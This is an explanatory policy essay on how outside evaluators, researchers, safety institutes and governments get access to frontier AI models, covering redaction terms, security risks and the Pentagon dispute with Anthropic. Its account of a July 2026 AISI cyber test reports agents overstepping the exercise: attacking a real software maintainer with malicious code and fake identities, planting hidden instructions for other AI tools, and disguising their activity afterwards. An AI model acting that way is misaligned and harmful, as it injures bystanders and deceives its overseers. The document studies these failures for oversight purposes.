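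METR's team has Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

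Anthropic itself chose METR. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named METR as an example in the September essay that promised embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, meaning they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

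METR's 2026 publications suggest that the public can end up with less to read when reviewers get deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. With a few noted exceptions, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published in October under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only a report that Anthropic wrote, so there was probably little to remove.

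METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR had seen internal data, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories announced in October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, which makes METR's independence more important.

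### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages from OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

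| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees or does |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of what it did |
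| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models for six weeks, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, with their unedited reasoning |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Analyses of the model's internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI also reviews and approves individual Transluce staff members, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

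OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses, although serious problems may appear in those models first. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so somebody outside the company's management will see them, but the public will not.

Apollo Research has agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may also ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is hard to apply because the most unfavourable evidence about an unreleased model is usually also confidential.

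OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that OpenAI's tests are poor, since that helps attackers much less.

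NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but considers the four organisations credible and their investigations valuable. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

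### How an honest auditor can cause harm

Auditors need more access than almost any other users and are unusually good at getting dangerous behaviour out of a model. Few are likely to want to misuse what they find. The larger dangers are that they will leak it by mistake, that someone will steal it, or that ties to the developer will make them more lenient.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the security side of this problem for RUSI, a British defence research institute. They drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluators, and Google supported the project. They identify seven categories of risk:

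- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, by stealing the weights or by training another model on the answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
- Safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into ignoring its safety training.
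- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: the evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and somebody exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, meaning the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. They rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table gives some of the high ratings, with examples of the recommended controls.

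| What the evaluator can do | Risks rated high | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Safety bypass | A time limit on testing, and rules for reporting flaws |
| Read the weights and internal workings | Model theft, accidental exposure | A secure environment from which nobody can export files |
| Change the weights | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence | Fine-tuning in an isolated system, and logins that expire automatically |
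| See the training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Access only to what the task requires |
| See the results of safety tests | Accidental exposure | Security training, and a duty to report incidents |

Even prompt-only access gets a high risk rating, because it lets evaluators look for jailbreaks, which is part of their job. The danger is that a working jailbreak could get out before the developer has fixed it, so the controls cover how evaluators store and report what they find.

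The ratings describe the access but not who holds it, and the controls address the evaluator's own security. Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's security before it gets access, security screening of its staff, and access tiers based on clearance or the scope of the work. If a university group wants to study a model's internal workings but keeps its files on ordinary shared computers, the developer could refuse, ask the university to build a secure facility, or let the group work on the developer's machines. The last option is the least burdensome for the group and keeps the weights on the developer's premises.

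The ratings are indicative. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their real examples did not involve evaluators. They also say that a security standard for outside access still needs to be developed, so for now each developer has to decide how much security is enough.

Attackers target evaluators, as two incidents at METR show. METR (2026) reported in August that someone had stolen one of its API keys for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Both happened before it had employee-like access to Anthropic. Working on Anthropic's laptops should at least reduce how much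 secret material METR has to store itself.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model, LLaMA, to researchers. It approved applicants case by case and gave them the weights. Within about a week, somebody had posted the complete model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, caused by human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta didn't intend the exposure, but somebody presumably uploaded the files on purpose. The approval process could confirm that an applicant worked at a university and had a sensible project, but it couldn't stop approved people, or anyone who got into their computers, from copying the files.

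The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many researchers receive the weights. Suppose that 1,000 researchers receive them and that each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them (invented figures). The chance of at least one leak is about 63%. If stricter vetting cut each researcher's chance to 1 in 10,000, the overall chance would still be nearly 10%. With only six recipients and the original vetting, it would be about 0.6%.

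Keeping the model weights on the developer's computers can improve security more than screening applicants more strictly. It also lets the developer accept people whose universities have weak security. However, researchers lose some independence because the developer can monitor and stop their work.

### When the auditor knows the developer

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company to check it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

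Friendships don't prove bias, and applying accountants' rules strictly might exclude many of the relatively few people who know how to evaluate these models. The objection about authority seems stronger. A bank cannot dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes, because a regulator with legal powers put them there. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic allows it to. METR's right to criticise redactions in public helps, since an unreasonable redaction would damage Anthropic's reputation, but using that right would still put METR's access at risk.

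Money creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire is a harder case. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. A contractor can be very useful for finding faults in training, but its approval should count for less than that of an organisation OpenAI has never tried to buy. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

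An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to speak frankly. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of self-policing. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and so has a firm view on the question. But if employees fear for their jobs, an evaluator may work alongside them for months and still not hear about the worst problems.

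### Researchers who apply or come uninvited

Embedded evaluators mostly investigate whether a model could escape control or help with serious harm. Other researchers study matters such as bias, privacy or bad medical advice, and developers may not want to invite them. *External Researcher Access to Closed Foundation Models*, a 2024 study by the consultancy AWO for Mozilla, concluded that independent researchers needed better conditions for studying companies' models. The same year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed, but neither document obliged developers to give researchers access.

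Some developers run researcher access programmes. In 2025, OpenAI's programme offered up to $1,000 in API credits and reviewed applications every three months, while Anthropic's gave free credits for work on AI safety. Credits help a doctoral student send a model 50,000 questions, but they do not by themselves reduce the model's refusals or let the student see its internal workings. This limits what the student can learn because, as Hurel and colleagues note, tests based on answers alone can misidentify why a model behaved as it did.

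Researchers who test safeguards also have to make requests that a developer's classifiers may treat as attacks, such as asking a model to help with a cyberattack to see whether it will. The developer can then close the account or, in principle, sue for breach of its terms. Researchers who fear either may drop the study for a safer subject, so its findings would be lost.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them, and the second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts for such testing. The legal promise is fairly easy to give, because a court or the developer can afterwards examine what the researcher did. Protecting accounts is harder, since an attacker would also claim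 to be doing research. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could review researchers in advance, or that developers could offer a transparent appeal against suspension.

Hurel and colleagues also recommend safe harbour provisions for good-faith research, but as part of a contract with an evaluator the developer has already accepted, so the provisions would not cover uninvited researchers.

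Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, promise to publish criteria for evaluators who apply for access, and not to retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as protecting users' data and following the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. The developer can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. But the code is voluntary, and its protection is much less certain for a student who used an ordinary account without applying.

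Bug bounties also let people take part in security testing without an invitation. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 and planned a security sprint with outside researchers. Bounties reward the finding, so researchers don't need a prestigious employer to earn one. However, the company decides which findings qualify, so bounties are a poor way to fund research into questions it doesn't want investigated.

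### When a regulator decides who counts as a researcher

The EU already has a procedure that takes much of this decision away from companies. It covers very large online platforms and search engines under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, and its detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A researcher who wants a platform's internal data, for example to study how its recommendations affect teenagers, applies to a national regulator. The procedure works as follows:

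1. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the funding, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The project must concern risks to society in the EU, and must need the data it asks for.
2. If the applicant qualifies, the regulator in the country where the platform is established grants the status of "vetted researcher" and sends the platform a request for the data.
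3. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative.
4. The regulator decides whether to change the request. It can later end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

The platform can still raise its security concerns, but it cannot refuse a researcher for criticising it. Status granted this way also applies to one project, which avoids treating every academic as qualified for everything.

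The EU can punish platforms that obstruct research. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. Access to public data comes under a separate part of Article 40.

The procedure wrongly denies vetted researcher status to skilled people without a research organisation, much as Anthropic's Red Team Access excludes individual bug hunters. It may also be too slow for AI. OpenAI announced four permissive security models between April and November 2026, so a regulator that took six months could approve a study of a model that the developer had already replaced.

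A stolen model can also do a different kind of damage from stolen platform data, because whoever has the weights can run it without safeguards. A regulator could address this by choosing the researchers while the developer provides a secure place for them to work. The regulator would need staff who could judge both the research and the security, and researchers would need some protection from a regulator that disliked their politics.

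### Keeping out critics

A developer that vets the people who study it can exclude those most likely to embarrass it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The companies were worried about trade secrets. This does not prove that either company has rejected an evaluator for being critical, but the public would have trouble finding out if one had.

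The companies' security reasons are serious. The LLaMA leak shows that approved researchers can lose control of a model, and the attacks on METR show that criminals try to gain access through evaluators. These reasons justify limiting how many people have deep access, requiring them to use secure machines and checking whether they can keep secrets. These measures would apply equally to friendly and hostile evaluators.

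Screening for conflicts of interest is easier to abuse. It can reasonably exclude someone who owns shares in a rival, but a developer could also use it to exclude someone who has campaigned for stricter laws or published an unflattering study. If the developer then admitted evaluators who had praised the company, it would clearly not be screening for impartiality.

A developer can cite security to withhold parts of an auditor's report even from a legislator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text of METR's November report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December because the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to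 verify.

In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a reason to keep information from the public does not justify keeping it from a committee that has to scrutinise the industry. Byrne's argument is the stronger one, provided the committee can protect the document. Anthropic is concerned about competitors, and it could address much of that concern by letting a few members read the report in a secure room.

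Developers could publish how many evaluators and researchers they turn away and why, which would make it easier to tell refusals made for security from those made for the developer's convenience. Transluce plans to do something similar for the access that OpenAI denies it. Where a reason is too sensitive to publish, an independent reviewer could examine it in confidence. An outside body could also choose some of the embedded evaluators, subject to the usual security checks, so that critics would not need the developer's goodwill to get a place.

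## AI safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body founded in 2023. Like METR, it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models by agreement. Developers still give both institutes versions of their models that ordinary customers don't get.

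### What the institutes need

AI safety institutes want access to models before release because developers can still fix or withhold them at that stage. For example, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether it would misbehave when given the chance.

The institute also wants to test models with their safeguards off. If a model refuses to attack a practice network, testers learn that the refusal worked, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute can switch off developers' cyber classifiers because it is a "trusted testing partner".

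Institutes need developers' records as well as tests, because testing alone cannot answer some questions. AISI researchers could measure the gap between how Claude Mythos 5 behaved and how it answered questions, but they could not explain it without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Private evaluators such as METR now get some of this access too. According to AISI, state bodies add national security expertise and can use related information in their tests. They can build a test around methods that hostile states use, which a private auditor may never hear about.

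### Voluntary agreements

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Two years later the White House completed a framework, also voluntary, for testing how well advanced American models can hack (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions working with a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI, so CAISI may have changed its name again.

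Britain signed legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. In October 2026 AISI wrote that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

A developer can agree to such terms easily because it can stop at any time. But the developer also decides which models the institute sees and how early. An institute that gets a model four days before release can run some tests but will struggle to persuade the developer to postpone the launch.

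### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff checked the AI agent on that system and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. They stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to break into. It tested seven models on them over 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. One of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine used Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs.

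The nine runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The figure of a fifth may therefore overstate how often agents start the behaviour without help.

In the worst run, the agent was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. Instead, it researched the maintainers of a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. It also tried to make other people's AI coding tools follow hidden instructions. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

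The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

Some causes were ordinary mistakes. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although some agents broke the rules even with the right instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI was also not monitoring the tests themselves. The activity began on 25 July and continued for up to three days before AISI's general security monitoring caught it.

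### Why instructions were not enough

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines how far alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as intended, contributed to it.

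During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated "personas". If this was an honest mistake, information showing that the targets were real should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

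After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction greatly reduced the attacks, but it still failed too often for testers to rely on it.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence points to motivated reasoning, in which the model favors a conclusion that lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 often took a project file containing instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file.

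Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people, so an institute could not solve the problem by avoiding Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, though perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. The experiment began with an attack already under way, so its rates don't show how often models would start one.

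### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in cyber tests. AISI also monitors runs as they happen and has reassessed how it designs its tests, including whether an agent can solve each task by the intended route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

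AISI also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It gave a few Anthropic researchers the unredacted records of the July runs and gave a larger group a redacted version. Developers usually decide how much an evaluator may see, but here Anthropic needed AISI's records to study its own model. METR is to review the incident independently.

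Other testers have also lost control of agents. Anthropic has described four incidents in tests built by an outside partner, who told Claude that it had no internet access when a configuration error had connected it. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again* that all these cases shared the same failure, a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running. The two views are compatible, since there was good reason to put the agents online but not to leave them unmonitored.

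### Operational security as part of the profile

AISI's staff are experts who meant well and had a good reason to want the safeguards off. These qualities make AISI look like an ideal user by the measures in Kembery and Reed's profile, but they did not protect the maintainer.

The profile also needs to cover operational security, meaning how well a user controls the model and its actions. Hurel and colleagues' categories of risk from evaluators mostly concern leaks and intrusions. The danger at AISI in July came from the model acting on the outside world rather than from theft, and strong passwords and vetted staff would not have stopped it.

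Skill may even add to this danger. Expert testers remove more safeguards, set harder challenges and run each test many times, and AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. If every run had an independent 1% chance of a serious act against an outsider (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such act over 122 runs would be about 71%. Monitoring that stopped nine in ten such acts would cut this to about 11%, but the tester's good intentions would not change either figure.

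Before switching off safeguards for an evaluator, a developer could ask:

- What can the agent reach outside the test, and who approved it?
- What watches the run, and can it block an action before it takes effect?
- Who has checked that the task is solvable and that the environment matches its description?
- How soon would the evaluator tell the developer and anyone affected about an incident?

Written assurances would be weak evidence, since the partner in Anthropic's four incidents presumably believed that its environment was offline. A drill would be better evidence. The developer could place a tempting but harmless target just outside the permitted area and check whether the evaluator's monitoring detects the agent trying to reach it.

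The answers also go out of date. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. An evaluator's security measures can be adequate for one model but not for a stronger one, so the developer should repeat the check for each major release.

### The setup error in December

A smaller mistake affected a later test. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, with safeguards off, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded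 in all 12 runs.

A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. The error made the test easier by an uncertain amount, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models still had to find their own route through the network.

This error harmed the measurement rather than a bystander. It still matters for access because AISI considers the result to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, and such ratings help determine who may use a model. An error in the other direction, such as a broken tool that made a dangerous model look weak, could lead a developer to release the model too widely. Checking the setup before a run therefore protects both bystanders and the people who rely on the result.

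### Institutes in other countries

AISI and CAISI belong to an international network with institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members compare methods and in July completed their first guidance on best practice. Sharing methods does not give members access to models for testing.

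Even Britain's access to new models was not secure. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that an official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

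The US government then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's access had been interrupted for 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

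The American argument has some force. A model that can find flaws in government systems threatens those systems until the flaws are fixed, and each additional party with access makes a leak more likely. But a delay of a few weeks can make an institute's findings too late to change a release.

If Britain can lose access at another government's request, institutes with less money and weaker ties to the US government can expect less access. The EU has a stronger legal position because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, but this does not guarantee early access to every new model.

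Safety institutes can have equal access to models even if the kind of access depends on what they want to test. Kenya's institute might want to know whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili. It could find out by chatting with the model while its safeguards are on, ideally before release, and its staff would judge the answers better than testers in London. This would be much less risky than a hacking test with the safeguards off, so a developer would have little reason to demand the same security. An institute that wanted to repeat AISI's cyber tests would need to take the same precautions as AISI.

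### Trusted by default or on conditions

There is a good case for trusting a state institute by default. It has a public mandate and no product to sell. It answers to ministers and a legislature, and its government can vet its staff more thoroughly than a company could. A long application would also use much of the short time available for testing before a release. AISI disclosed its own failure within a week of finding it, as a trustworthy tester should.

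A developer could use conditions on access to delay an examiner whose findings it feared. Few developers could credibly criticize an examiner's safety practices, either. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing.

State bodies are too varied to be trusted as a single group. They include intelligence services, which may prefer to exploit a flaw rather than report it. The NCSC, which helps AISI design its cyber ranges, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That connection gives AISI much of its expertise, but a developer has no easy way to check what happens to every flaw that a test uncovers. A rule that trusted all state institutes would also cover those of governments that most developers would not want to help.

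It seems that a developer can accept an allied government's word about who its testers are and why they want the model, but should ask for evidence that they can contain it. The strictest requirements should apply to tests that combine disabled safeguards with an open internet connection, as AISI's did in July. Real attackers are online, so cutting the connection entirely would make some tests less realistic. A list of permitted sites with live monitoring may be a better compromise.

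Developers should not write this security standard alone, and they should have to meet it in their own laboratories. Governments have begun to publish advice on the subject, such as Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*. A shared standard would let an institute prove its security once instead of negotiating with each company. A developer that turned away an institute meeting the standard would have to give a reason other than security.

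## Governments as customers and as gatekeepers

A government whose institute tests a model may also buy it and decide who else can use it. In 2026 the US government did all three with Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed out that by mid-June one department had blacklisted the company as too dangerous for government use, and another had restricted its models as too dangerous for foreigners to use.

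### Government versions of a model

Much government work is ordinary office work that a public model can do, but safeguards meant for the public interfere when an agency works on a dangerous subject. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff requests. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the CDC's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this episode and the government versions of Claude.

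American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Claude Gov's filters are much weaker than the commercial model's. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

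The usage policy is looser too. As of January 2026, it allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own.

Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these two limits and can't directly see how the department uses the model. A small security firm in the Cyber Verification Program normally has to let Anthropic keep its prompts, whereas the Pentagon only has to accept the terms. The difference is understandable, because no private company could expect to read classified work. But the contract shows only that the department agreed to the limits, not that its staff keep to them. It still has some value, because an official who receives a forbidden order can point to it, and Anthropic would have grounds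 to end the arrangement if a breach became public.

The government also vetted the developer, granting Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025, Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Both use limits were in force throughout, and the department did not treat them as a security risk at the time.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be, an objection that better models could remove. Its objection on surveillance, which only new law could answer, was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address.

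Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. This argument is strong because an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and because a commander needs to know that a tool won't refuse in the middle of an operation. The department's lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC's refused requests, although it was the commercial model that had refused them, not Claude Gov.

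The department could have bought from another supplier, and Anthropic offered several times to help it switch. Instead, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give way by 27 February, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

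After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The DOD formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

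The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The department had first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into models already in use, but later retreated from that claim. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that was criticising it in the press. The judge accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but not that it could impose these wider penalties.

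On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk of the kind the law covers. The court had refused in April to suspend the label. MeriTalk reported that the court had weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict.

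In September the U.S. appeals court upheld restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

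The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, a developer that limits what a government customer may do with a model could also lose business from that government's contractors.

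### States and contractors outside the contract

A usage policy restrains only the governments that agree to it. Surveillance is one of seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's September misuse report, whose cases include systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. The Russian-speaking operator whose methods fit Russian state espionage also spied on individuals. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, looking especially for Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It also took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and suppressed read receipts so the owners wouldn't notice it copying their messages. It used flaws in camera-streaming services to gain access to victims' live video.

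Spies don't apply for government accounts, so a developer can't attach terms to their access and has to detect them by their conduct. "All lawful uses" also has a weakness as a general standard, because surveillance of dissidents is lawful in some of the countries that practise it most. A developer that accepts this standard for one government would need another reason to refuse it to the next, such as a lack of independent courts.

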